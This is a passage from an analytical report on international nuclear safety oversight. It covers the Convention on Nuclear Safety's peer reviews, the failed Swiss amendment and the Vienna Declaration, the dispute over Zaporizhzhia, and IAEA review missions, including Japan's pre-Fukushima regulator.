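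The parties had also complained about partial participation at their previous two meetings. They have asked the IAEA to continue training delegates, which will help countries that lack expertise but will do less for those that cannot spare the staff or the money to travel.

Iran, which has a nuclear power reactor at Bushehr on the Gulf, is neither a party to the Convention nor one of the six states that have signed but not ratified it. Several parties told GAO in 2009 and 2010, shortly before the plant started up, that Iran should join, and an IAEA mission to Iran's regulator recommended the same in early 2010. Russia, which was helping to build the plant, suggested that it might make further help conditional on Iran's joining. Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, on the other side of the Gulf, are all parties. The Convention does not require Iran to give them reports or information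 for their emergency planning, and they cannot use the review meetings to ask for either.

### What members thought of it in 2009

GAO surveyed the parties from October to December 2009. It sent an online questionnaire to all 64 parties for which the Convention was then in force, and 32 completed it, 19 with nuclear power plants and 13 without. GAO promised not to identify anyone's answers. It also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, nine of which had completed the questionnaire, so it heard from 40 parties in all.

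Nearly all the respondents said the Convention had been very or somewhat useful in strengthening nuclear safety, both at home and worldwide. They most often credited the duties to have an effective, independent regulator and to write National Reports. Three-quarters thought these reports had improved over the previous ten years. According to detailed results that GAO published separately, 13 respondents called peer review very effective at encouraging parties to describe and acknowledge their problems, 17 called it somewhat effective, and the other two did not know. Only 20 found it effective at producing enough technical detail to understand specific safety concerns, and ten chose the neutral answer.

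GAO's survey collected officials' opinions of a process they take part in, and half the parties did not answer. GAO found that the parties that answered and those that did not were similar in region, length of membership and number of reactors, but this does not show whether governments that valued the Convention were more likely to reply. The respondents operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors. Japan must have replied, because it had 54 reactors and only 33 were in countries that did not. The survey ended 15 months before the Fukushima accident, and GAO had not asked whether the reviews would identify a plant with inadequate protection against a tsunami.

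Half the respondents said the lack of performance metrics limited the Convention's usefulness. Parties describe their measures in prose, and no common set of figures shows whether a country's plants have become safer since its last report. GAO recommended that the United States press for metrics and noted that WANO, the operators' association, already published indicators such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. The State Department agreed in general, but warned that it would be hard to find measures comparable across so many programmes, and harder to reach consensus on them.

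The parties did not reach a consensus on metrics. The United States proposed them at the review meeting of April 2011, but the Fukushima accident a few weeks earlier left no time for such proposals. Another country's similar proposal failed in 2012. A working group left metrics out of its recommendations in 2013, and the 2014 review meeting did not discuss them. GAO nevertheless closed its recommendation as implemented, because it had asked the State Department only to encourage the other parties to use metrics, and the department had done so.

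### Confidentiality and public pressure

The Convention requires the parties to keep the content of their debates confidential. In 1997 GAO reported that American officials expected peer review to bring countries' safety practices before the "bar of world public opinion". In practice the audience consists of other governments' experts, and the public sees what those governments choose to release.

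Supporters of confidentiality argue that officials admit more in private, and that some governments would not have joined without it. Some parties told GAO that confidentiality had made their own reports more comprehensive. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents opposed letting the public observe review meetings, but most wanted the public to have more access to the results. The case for openness is that a government may care more about its own voters and newspapers than about the opinion of foreign regulators. Experts on agreements that rely on peer review told GAO that publishing each country's progress can play a key part in getting countries to comply.

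Neither side of the debate over confidentiality has strong evidence. The evidence for the benefits of confidentiality is the word of officials whom it protects, and GAO did not compare the reports of parties that publish with those of parties that do not. One incident during GAO's audit favours openness. On 15 March 2010 the auditors told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its answers to other countries' questions were missing from the IAEA's public website, and the commission had them posted two days later.

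At that time the IAEA posted a National Report on its public website only if the government agreed. The number of parties that published there rose from 23 of 46 for the 1999 meeting to 30 of 55 for 2005, and then fell. For the 2008 meeting, GAO gives 26 reports in its text and 28 in its chart, both less than half of the 60 due. Japan, South Korea and Belgium were among eight countries that posted their reports for 2005 but not for 2008. Even fewer governments published their answers to questions, with only five doing so for 2008.

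The parties have since reversed the rule. The IAEA now publishes each National Report about 90 days after the review meeting unless the government objects. Only 12 reports from the 2026 cycle were on its website when the meeting took place, but the rest were to follow in July. A government can no longer keep its report private by doing nothing. It has to object, and the report's absence from the website will show that it did. The timing still limits public pressure, because many reports come out only after the questioning is over, too late for a local newspaper or campaign group to suggest a question to a friendly delegation.

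Publishing the national reports probably makes them somewhat less candid, since a regulator that expects its own parliament to read a report may word it more carefully. But the debates stay closed, so officials can still be frank there. The case for more openness is stronger for the Country Review Reports, which contain the Challenges and Suggestions for each country. Under the 2023 guidelines, these go only to the other parties, but a government can still show its citizens what the other countries found, as Sweden's regulator did by putting its report on its website in 2026.

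## The limits of a treaty without sanctions

With few exceptions, the governments that negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 1992 and 1994 chose to leave out any power to fine a party, suspend it or send it inspectors.

### What the negotiators refused

During the drafting, GAO asked representatives of 24 IAEA member states what the treaty should contain. Eighteen of these states ran 87% of the world's civil nuclear plants. Representatives of 21 states wanted general safety principles and opposed enforcement by the IAEA or any other international body. All but one of the 21 had nuclear plants in operation or under construction. The other three had no reactors but were neighbours of countries that did. Their representatives wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator, and two also wanted compulsory inspections. These views largely matched the states' interests,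 since an international regulator would have given orders to states with reactors and protected people in neighbouring countries.

The 21 mostly cited national sovereignty. Some added that reactor designs were too varied for one set of rules and that agreeing on binding wording would take too long. The United States also warned that states might settle on standards weaker than many national programmes already had. Officials from two of the three neighbouring states told GAO that this concern was misplaced, because Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards and the aim was to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum. They were probably right, since a minimum does not stop a government from demanding more.

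Some states that opposed binding standards would have accepted them as a yardstick for the peer reviews. The United States was among several that opposed even this, partly because it thought the reviewers' experience mattered more than standards. The working group could not agree on the question in January 1993.

The main argument for weak duties was that stricter ones would keep out the countries with dangerous reactors. Stoiber (1994), in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where he ran the international programmes, that some governments feared being "automatically in violation" as soon as they signed. That March, Senator Bob Graham had proposed a sanction in a resolution calling for a ban on exporting nuclear power technology to countries that did not abide by the convention. Stoiber replied that the treaty was not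 necessarily meant to punish countries for falling short. He also wrote that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator, although three had told GAO a year earlier that they wanted one and may have given up by then.

The loose text also suited countries with strong regulators. Heltemes (1994), a member of the American delegation, reported in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention* that the final draft would require no changes to American regulations, plants or practice. Richer countries avoided a duty to help as well. Pakistan's representative on the IAEA's Board wanted suppliers to guarantee "unhindered access to nuclear safety technology", but the developed countries preferred to mention cooperation only as a general objective.

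### Did weak duties buy wide membership?

Countries joined quickly. By March 1997, less than three years after the conference adopted the text, 65 had signed and 35 were bound by it, according to the legal scholar Monica Washington in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*. Eight years later, every state with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, including Russia and Ukraine, whose older reactors had worried the drafters most.

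This fits the argument but does not prove it, because nobody can say who would have joined a stricter treaty. Iran did not join even though the treaty's duties were weak, but strict conditions worked where governments had something to gain, as with the reactor closures that the European Union demanded of new members. Legal powers may also go unused. Washington found that the IAEA had never made an uninvited safety inspection of a project it assisted, although it had the right to.

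Fewer countries with dangerous reactors would probably have joined a treaty with an international regulator, and the regulator might have done little. But the negotiators never found out whether those countries would have accepted a compromise, such as reviews that measured each party against the IAEA's standards.

### The Swiss amendment

Three years before the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, other governments had raised concerns about Japan at the 2008 review meeting, according to documents described in Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. They criticised Japan for being slow to overhaul a reporting system that had let through falsified inspection data, and urged it to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes. Japan's next report, in 2010, nevertheless declared that it had implemented the Convention. In *A Failed Effort to Toughen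 Nuclear Safety Standards*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Hibbs (2015) judged that Japan had not met the treaty's provisions on an independent regulator and safe siting. The reviewers had identified part of the problem, but the treaty gave them no way to make Japan act.

Right after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal to add one paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention, which deals with design and construction. The paragraph would require new plants to be designed to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time, and would apply the same objectives to existing plants. At the 2014 review meeting, the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a diplomatic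 conference on the proposal. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them with the vote.

Most of the opposition concerned old reactors. Hibbs explained that governments had little difficulty in principle with applying the proposal to new plants, but countries with older ones, above all the United States, argued that some would have to close because upgrades would be too expensive or not feasible. European governments had required operators to upgrade their plants continually for years, when regulated electricity markets let companies recover the expense. American utilities faced competition from cheap natural gas. Bloomberg reported that France's operator was spending about $13 billion on safety features for 59 reactors, while American companies would spend about $3 billion on roughly 100. That is about $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United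 States, although these figures do not measure how much the spending improved safety.

By October 2014 Russia had changed sides and was working with the United States against the amendment, even though the two countries' relations were at their worst since the Cold War. Russian diplomats did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Diplomats said the amendment had some support from China and India, which were mostly building new plants and had fewer old ones to upgrade.

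Other objections were legal and commercial. A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* said that for opponents it was "a matter of national sovereignty". Some governments doubted their parliaments would ratify an amendment, and others were unsure what an obligation to upgrade would mean in engineering terms. A senior American official quoted in the Reuters report *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) said that ratification would have distracted from getting every party to take part fully in the reviews. Reactor makers worried the rules would favour a competitor's design. The American AP1000 is meant to keep a molten core inside the reactor vessel, whereas the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside it.

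Switzerland might have won a vote on its amendment. Heltemes had warned in 1994 that countries without reactors could one day make up two-thirds of the parties and rewrite the Convention, and in 2015 most of the EU, including France, also supported the change. But the amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of the 77, and opponents could decline to ratify it. Hans Wanner, the director of the Swiss regulator, said in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that a large number of reactors would then have remained exempt. The parties to another nuclear treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, agreed an amendment in 2005, but it did not have enough ratifications to take effect until 2016.

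Switzerland gave up its proposed amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and on 9 February 2015 the conference unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The convention's report on the conference contains both texts.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on parties that ratified it | Political; the principles guide the parties "as appropriate" |
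| New plants: releases | Design must aim at "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination" | Design is to aim at "mitigating" such releases, and at "avoiding" early ones and those large enough to need long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | The objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants", to find and carry out appropriate improvements | Regular assessments are to find improvements "oriented to meet the above objective"; those that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" are to follow "in a timely manner" |
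| IAEA standards | Not mentioned | National rules are to take them into account |
| Review | The Convention's ordinary reports and meetings | National Reports are to cover the principles and planned upgrades, starting with the 2017 meeting |

The Declaration kept nearly all of the substance for new plants. Wanner considered it more specific in places, for example on early releases. It also brought the IAEA's standards into the review process, after the negotiators of 1993 had failed to agree on them, and it applied at once to every party.

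The Declaration did less for older plants. It added regular reassessment and a goal to work towards to the Convention's existing duty to make reasonably practicable improvements, but a party can still decline an upgrade it considers impracticable. The Swiss wording would have made the objective itself a legal duty for old reactors, although its reference to "appropriate" improvements also left room for argument. France's regulator called the outcome a setback because it did not strengthen the parties' legal obligations, while Wanner called it a success. The European Union had already written similar aims into binding law for its members in 2014.

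The parties put a review of their technical criteria on the agenda of the 2017 meeting, as the Declaration had promised, and reaffirmed its principles at the 2023 meeting. The 2026 report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety has one paragraph on the Declaration, which records that National Reports "confirmed continued alignment" with it. The paragraph mentions no upgraded plant and no party that fell short, and the five common issues chosen for the next reports do not include upgrading older plants. The National Reports contain more detail, but the parties' collective assessment does not show whether the Declaration has changed anything.

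### A plant under occupation

The negotiators had assumed that each government would control its own reactors. On 4 March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, with six reactors. Staff shut down the last of them that September, but the cooling pumps still need electricity. In March 2026 two associations of European regulators warned in their *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026) that Zaporizhzhia and other Ukrainian sites had frequently lost all outside power. They noted that nuclear plants are not designed to rely on diesel generators for long periods. The UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's Board, blamed Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system for the worsening risk.

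The Convention has no rules for war. The law of armed conflict restricts attacks on nuclear power plants, through a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but provides no regular review of how a captured plant is run.

The Summary Report of the 2023 review meeting needed consensus, and the war dominated the argument over it. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Joint Review Meeting to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), one of Ukraine's proposals for the meeting's reports concerned Russia's membership of the IAEA's Board, which a review meeting has no power to change. The parties issued a Summary Report, but many were unhappy with it. The *Joint Statement* (2023) published by Canada's regulator, the CNSC, expresses regret that the report did not accurately reflect the discussion. The UK government's *Ukraine* (2023) records that 41 parties signed a joint statement condemning Russia's actions.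 Critics of Russia could therefore publish their view but could not get it into the text that all the parties adopted.

By 2026 the parties were also arguing about who could report on the Zaporizhzhia plant. Russia claimed in its National Report that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. The claim follows from Russia's declared annexation of the Zaporizhzhia region in September 2022, after which President Putin ordered his government to take over the plant as federal property. The UN General Assembly declared the annexation invalid. Jurisdiction matters because the Convention defines a party's nuclear installations as the civil plants under its jurisdiction. If the other parties had reviewed Zaporizhzhia as part of the Russian programme, they would have gone some way towards accepting the seizure.

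In a written statement to the IAEA meeting, 26 EU states and Euratom condemned the claim, and 11 other countries aligned themselves with it. Hungary and the United States were in neither group. Britain argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, citing Article 4, under which each party carries out its obligations through its own national law. Britain added that Russian interference prevented Ukraine's regulator and the plant's licence holder from doing their jobs under Articles 8 and 9, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

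Canada worked on the text and agreed a strategy with like-minded governments to have the subject discussed in several Country Groups, so that it would also appear in the reports on individual countries. CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by the regulator's staff, claims some credit for the result but acknowledges that the war complicated the reviews.

The 2026 Summary Report says that one party, which it does not name, had lost control of an installation and could only partly fulfil its obligations. That party can only be Ukraine. The report does not say who took the plant, and it does not reject Russia's reporting, although Britain had asked for that. A footnote records that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia and refers readers to their statements in a separate report by the meeting's president. Ukraine's supporters thus got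 its loss of control into a text that Russia did not block, but they had to leave Russia out of it. At the same meeting, Russia was one of three countries that gave presentations on strengthening national regulators.

Even a sharper Summary Report would not have given the review a reliable account of the six reactors at Zaporizhzhia, because the review relies on each state to report on its own reactors. Most governments recognize Ukraine's right to report on the plant, but Ukrainian inspectors cannot work there freely. Russia has access, but the same governments reject its reports.

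### The IAEA's improvised remedy

The IAEA has tried to fill this gap without a treaty behind it. In March 2022 Rafael Grossi, who had chaired the 2015 conference and was by then the Agency's Director General, set out "seven indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety and security in war. They are:

- physical integrity of the facilities
- working safety and security systems
- staff who can make decisions free of undue pressure
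- secure outside power
- uninterrupted supplies
- effective radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements
- reliable communication with the regulator

Most of these restate what any plant needs in peacetime. IAEA staff can use them as a checklist to report which conditions are missing without first settling who owns the plant. At the UN Security Council in May 2023, Grossi added five principles for Zaporizhzhia, including that nobody should attack the plant, fire from it or store heavy weapons there.

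A small IAEA team has been at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since September 2022. Its members can inspect, ask questions and publish what they find, which gives other governments information independent of both sides in the war. They cannot give orders, and the plant's Russian-controlled management has at times refused or delayed their access. The IAEA has achieved more as a mediator. In autumn 2025 the plant ran on diesel generators for about a month, until both armies let crews repair the power lines under local truces that the IAEA had negotiated.

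Member states can use the Agency's findings as grounds for protest. *Restart of ZNPP reactors possible only after return to Ukrainian control*, a report by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, says 48 of them told the Board that Russian control compromises the seven pillars. They cited the Agency's reports of troops and military equipment at the site, and declared that the reactors could restart only once Ukraine had the plant back. Neither the Board nor the parties to the Convention can stop Russia from restarting a reactor before then.

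## IAEA review missions to regulators and plants

IAEA review teams normally visit at a government's invitation, stay for two or three weeks, and leave a list of non-binding recommendations. The IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, are there because of a war. The most important missions for power reactors are the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), which reviews plants, and the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which reviews regulators and the laws behind them.

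The IAEA created the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006 by merging several older, overlapping reviews, and France hosted the first full-scope mission that year. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the IAEA's report of an early mission, calls the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" and presents it as a way for regulators to learn from one another.

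### From invitation to follow-up

An IRRS mission starts with a formal request from the government, which then agrees the scope with the IAEA. The host can limit the review to power plants, for example, or add research reactors, hospitals and waste stores. But every host has to accept a core that includes the legal framework, licensing, inspection and enforcement, as Gavrilas (2024), who headed the staff of the US regulator, the NRC, explained to its commissioners in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*. The NRC's staff had considered a mission devoted to new reactor and fuel technologies, but the IAEA said it could not support one.

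The host then assesses itself by answering a questionnaire based on the IAEA's requirements, and sends the answers to the reviewers along with the relevant laws and procedures. The IAEA has cut the number of questions by 75%, but nearly all the regulators that the NRC consulted said their second mission had taken at least as much work as their first.

The IAEA recruits senior regulators from other countries for each review team and adds a few of its own staff. They normally spend two weeks in the country, whatever the size of its nuclear programme, and the host pays for their travel. They interview the regulator's managers and staff, meet operators and other ministries, and join inspections to see how the inspectors work.

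Reviewers quote the clause of the IAEA standard that supports each finding. A recommendation means that the host falls short of a requirement. A suggestion proposes a better way of meeting one, and a good practice is something other countries might copy. IRRS reports warn that the number of findings is not a measure of the regulator's quality or a basis for comparing countries.

On the last day, the team presents its main conclusions. The final report usually follows about three months later, and the government decides whether to publish it. According to JAIF (2020), the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up mission two to four years after the first. The second team reviews each earlier finding and closes those on which the host has done enough. It can also close a finding before the work is complete if it is confident the host will finish.

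An OSART takes the same steps at a single plant. Most of the reviewers run plants elsewhere, and they compare what they see in the control room, the workshops and the training centre with IAEA standards and the industry's best practice. They make recommendations and suggestions, and identify good practices. The IAEA states that these missions do not check compliance with national rules or evaluate a plant's overall safety. The operator generally invites a follow-up after about 18 months, when the reviewers judge whether it has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it or made too little progress.

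The IAEA's other review services are narrower. They include:

- EPREV, on preparedness for nuclear and radiological emergencies
- TranSAS, on how a state applies the IAEA's transport regulations
- SEED, on the choice of a site and protection against external hazards such as earthquakes
- TSR, on the design of a plant and its safety analysis
- SALTO, on running a plant beyond its original lifetime
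- PROSPER, on how an operator learns from its own and others' experience
- ARTEMIS, on radioactive waste, spent fuel and decommissioning
- RISS, an advisory mission on the control of radiation sources, which the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) describes as a service for states that are setting up or improving their regulation
- IPPAS, on protection against theft and sabotage, which, as ONR notes, can address recommendations to the sites themselves as well as to the government and the regulator

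### Who invites them

The IAEA has carried out more than 200 OSART missions since 1982 and more than 100 IRRS missions since 2006, counting follow-ups. In recent years it has carried out six to eight OSART missions a year. The world's power reactors are spread over more than 150 sites, so at that rate a plant could expect a mission about once every two decades.

Countries without a nuclear power programme can host IRRS missions, as Thailand did in 2025. The IAEA has also hosted one to review its own safety arrangements. Some countries with large programmes have been slower to invite teams. India, which has run power reactors since 1969, received its first OSART mission in 2012. Greg Rzentkowski, then the IAEA's director of nuclear installation safety, urged all states with nuclear plants to use the OSART service, "in particular those that have not hosted a mission in recent years".

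The United States has the most reactors of any country. By September 2024 it had hosted one IRRS mission, in 2010, and a follow-up in 2014. It limited the review to operating reactors because it thought a full review would be too burdensome. The 20 experts made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and recorded 25 good practices. The five-person follow-up team closed one of the recommendations and all but one of the suggestions, and the NRC finished work on the other recommendation in 2018. Americans have often served as reviewers abroad, including on the missions to Japan in 2007, 2016 and 2020.

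### Japan in 2007

In 2007, Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, both of which promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work, and a third body did some of the inspections.

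Five people spent four days in Tokyo in February 2007 preparing the mission. They wanted the main team to have "sufficient contact with reality", which meant meeting local inspectors, operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations. The main mission ran from 25 to 30 June, with ten experts from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's regulator. The team watched an inspection, visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant and met the other public bodies and representatives of the industry. The introduction to its report mentions no meeting with a local government or a non-governmental organisation.

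Japan had asked for a review of power plants only, without radiation protection. The team applied an IAEA requirement that a regulator be "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology, and concluded that NISA's separation from the energy agency met it. The team noted that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. On this point it suggested only that legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future.

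The reviewers' conclusion covered only NISA's independence from the energy agency, which was part of the same ministry. They made no finding about its independence from the minister, who oversaw both agencies and had delegated NISA its powers, even though they recorded that the ministry promoted nuclear energy.

The team also thought the responsibilities of the various bodies "seem intertwined", and recommended that Japan clarify who did what, especially in producing safety guides. It found that NISA paid less attention to management and human performance than to technical matters. It advised NISA to build "frank and open yet formal" relations with the industry, and listed NISA's programme for managing those relations among the most relevant good practices.

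### What the Diet's investigators found

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, including a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and two lawyers. It held 900 hours of hearings and reported in 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the commission found that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", in which NISA in effect let TEPCO regulate itself.

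According to the commission, NISA told operators that they need not plan for a station blackout, the loss of all mains and backup power, because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write a report explaining why such planning was unnecessary. In 2006 NISA ordered companies to recheck their plants' resistance to earthquakes by 2009. TEPCO sent in incomplete interim reports and decided internally to put off the final ones until 2016. By March 2011 it had done none of the required work on the three reactors whose cores melted.

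The commission got its evidence on the blackout report by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests. The IAEA's reviewers had no such power. They relied on six days in the country, a self-assessment that NISA had written and interviews that NISA had helped arrange. They praised NISA's staff for being open, and the staff may well have answered every question openly, but a regulator is unlikely to disclose in its self-assessment that it asks companies to draft its justifications.

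The method also made some technical gaps hard to see. The team relied mainly on two IAEA standards, one on a state's legal framework and one on a regulator's management, and neither deals with plant design. In *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, Morimoto and Sawada (2021) noted that Japan's design rules had since 1977 covered only short blackouts of about half an hour. The United States adopted a stricter requirement in 1988, after which every American plant could withstand a blackout of at least four hours. An IAEA guide also advised considering a blackout even where power supplies were very reliable. Morimoto and Sawada conceded that a stricter rule might not have prevented the Fukushima accident, but thought it would have prepared the plant's staff better.

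For the same reason, the review could not have shown whether a particular plant was strong enough. On 16 July 2007, sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant harder than its designers had allowed for.

Morimoto and Sawada also pointed out that Japan had limited the scope of the 2007 review and had still not requested a follow-up when they wrote. Under the interval that JAIF cites, one would have been due between mid-2009 and mid-2011. Changes at the top of NISA, where directors general served for about two years each, cannot have helped. The one who opened the 2007 mission left the following month, and his successor had also left by the time of the accident.

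The 2007 IRRS mission to Japan is strong evidence against the IAEA's description of such missions as "an adequate indicator" of how effective and efficient a country's regulatory oversight is. The reviewers were experienced and found some real faults, but they missed the most important one because it lay in dealings they did not see.

### Japan's later missions

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Japan invited the IAEA again in January 2016. The team had 19 experts from 17 countries, and its review was much broader, covering research reactors, waste, radiation sources and the plants that process nuclear fuel. Japan left out transport, medical uses and the work under way at Fukushima Daiichi. Philippe Jamet, a French regulator who had attended the close of the 2007 mission as an IAEA director,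 led the team.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praises the new regulator for its independence and transparency and for quickly turning the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident into rules. Unlike the 2007 assessment, this one could be based on a visible change in the law.

The team was much harsher about inspections. Laws and ordinances fixed most inspections in detail, and the NRA could carry out one important type only after the operator had applied for it. Inspectors had a legal right of free access only during set periods. At other times they relied on agreements with the companies, and in practice they made no unannounced inspections. If they found a problem on an ordinary day, they needed approval from senior managers or the NRA's commissioners to start an inspection in response. The reviewers watched inspectors in a control room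 tick off the indicators on their checklist and ignore numerous alarms that were going off.

The 2007 team, though mistaken on another point, correctly found that the inspection law was needlessly complex. The 2016 team found the approach "essentially the same". Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 team, said Japan had never acted on the 2007 finding, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

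Training was another weakness. New Japanese inspectors took a two-week course, usually after working for up to two years under a senior colleague, and had no regular retraining. Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* contrasted the course with the two years of training that American inspectors receive, but the supervised work made the gap smaller than this suggests.

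The 2016 team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. At the follow-up in January 2020, 12 experts closed 10 recommendations and 12 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). Japan had amended its laws, given the NRA more resources and improved the training of inspectors. The IAEA (2020) listed the right to make unannounced inspections at any time among the NRA's achievements. The team still wanted the NRA to finish its internal management system and strengthen its oversight of workers' radiation protection. It also reviewed transport, which the 2016 mission had not covered, and made four recommendations.

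Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian who led the follow-up, encouraged the NRA to talk more with the industry, arguing that frequent contact did not compromise its independence. Japan's regulator had good reason to keep its distance after 2011, but inspectors who rarely speak to operators will miss things. Other regulators face the same difficulty.

Japan hosted its third full mission from 26 January to 6 February 2026. The IAEA sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's website notice *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board that the team had observed "a highly independent regulator" with clear leadership, and that Japan had begun to act on the recommendations and suggestions. This is the host's own summary, and NISA could have written something similar in 2007. It is more credible now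 because Japan has changed the regulator's legal position and its inspectors' powers, and has invited three teams in ten years.

### The 95% figure

Neither of the main services has had much outside scrutiny. The best-known measure of success comes from the IAEA's analysis of the 35 OSART follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018. Operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of the findings. Rzentkowski said this showed "just how effective OSART missions are" in supporting member states' work on safety.

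The figure is good evidence that plants which invite a team take its advice seriously. Managers could have set the report aside, as Japan did with part of its 2007 review. At Cernavoda in Romania, which hosted a mission in 2016, the site's vice president said the plant had sometimes gone further than the team recommended. Operators have a practical reason to act, because they know the reviewers will probably return in 18 months.

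The 95% figure has several weaknesses as a measure of safety. It covers only plants that accepted a review and then a second one. A plant whose managers ignored the first team would be less likely to ask for another, and so would not appear in the total. The figure also combines finished work with work that was going well, and the IAEA did not publish the split in its summary. Because each finding counts once, an operator can reach a high score by quickly correcting many small problems while a costly one remains unresolved.

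The figure also does not show whether the teams found the most important problems. If reviewers overlook a weak flood defence, the operator can resolve every finding without fixing it. Measuring the missions' effect on safety would require comparing plants that hosted them with similar plants that did not, using records such as equipment failures or unplanned shutdowns over many years. Even that would be difficult, because well-run plants may be the most willing to invite outsiders.

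Follow-up missions to regulators have produced lower rates, at least for recommendations. Japan's 10 out of 13 is about 77%, and the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety* reports that a team in January 2024 closed 19 of the 24 recommendations the UK had received in 2019, or 79%. Regulators often need a parliament to change the law before they can comply, whereas a plant manager can usually rewrite a procedure, so the lower rates do not mean that regulators care less.

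The NRC's 2024 options paper is one of the few frank assessments of a mission's benefits and drawbacks. The NRC has an interest in the subject, as a past host that also supplies reviewers. The paper lists the benefits as the chance to find weaknesses, exchange expertise and raise public confidence, but notes that some of them are hard to quantify. It lists the drawbacks as staff time, the burden on other agencies and the risk to the NRC's reputation.

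### Should missions be compulsory?

Governments currently decide whether a team comes, what it may look at and, in practice, whether it returns. Governments with the most to hide can therefore refuse missions. This is the main argument for compulsory missions, which Russia and Switzerland proposed unsuccessfully after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, suggested a milder version, in which IAEA experts would review a randomly chosen tenth of the world's reactors over three years. That would have meant about 15 reactors a year, roughly twice the number of OSARTs in recent years. The IAEA's members kept missions voluntary in the Action Plan they adopted that September.

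Random selection would also have made a 95% follow-up rate informative about reactors in general, whereas the present figure applies only to plants that volunteered.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that regulators are more candid when they have invited the reviewers. A regulator that has asked for advice has a reason to describe its problems, since otherwise it gets nothing useful. If missions were compulsory, it would treat the reviewers as inspectors, have lawyers check the self-assessment and show visitors its best plant. More missions would also need more reviewers, and the people qualified to do the work have jobs at home, many of them with regulators that are short of staff.

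Japan's experience only partly supports this argument, because an invitation seems to bring candour when the regulator already wants to change. In 2016 the NRA had identified several of the team's main points in its own self-assessment, including the complexity of the inspection law. It could not change the law itself, so a recommendation to the government from foreign experts probably helped it press for the change. NISA had also invited its reviewers, who found its staff open, but the Diet's commission had to force NISA to hand over the evidence that mattered.

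Compulsory reviews would probably have helped Japan a little. A rule on their scope and timing would have brought a team back by mid-2011 at the latest, and NISA would have had to explain why it had done nothing about inspections. The rule would not have exposed the dealings over station blackouts unless reviewers could also demand documents, and governments that refused compulsory visits would hardly have granted that much greater power.

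The European Union requires its members to invite a review of their regulators at least once every ten years, but the mission itself remains cooperative. Other governments can also ask a country awkward questions about these missions. In 2022, while dealing with the American report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the NRC's commissioners gave their staff a prepared answer to questions about IRRS missions. The staff were to call the missions valuable, say that the United States had taken part in "numerous" of them and promise a self-assessment.

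That promise led to the options paper two years later. The board representing the American states that regulate radioactive materials advised against taking part because the work would unduly burden those states. The NRC's staff still recommended inviting a team to review radioactive materials, which the 2010 mission had left out. The review would not cover operating reactors.

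## WANO peer reviews among plant operators

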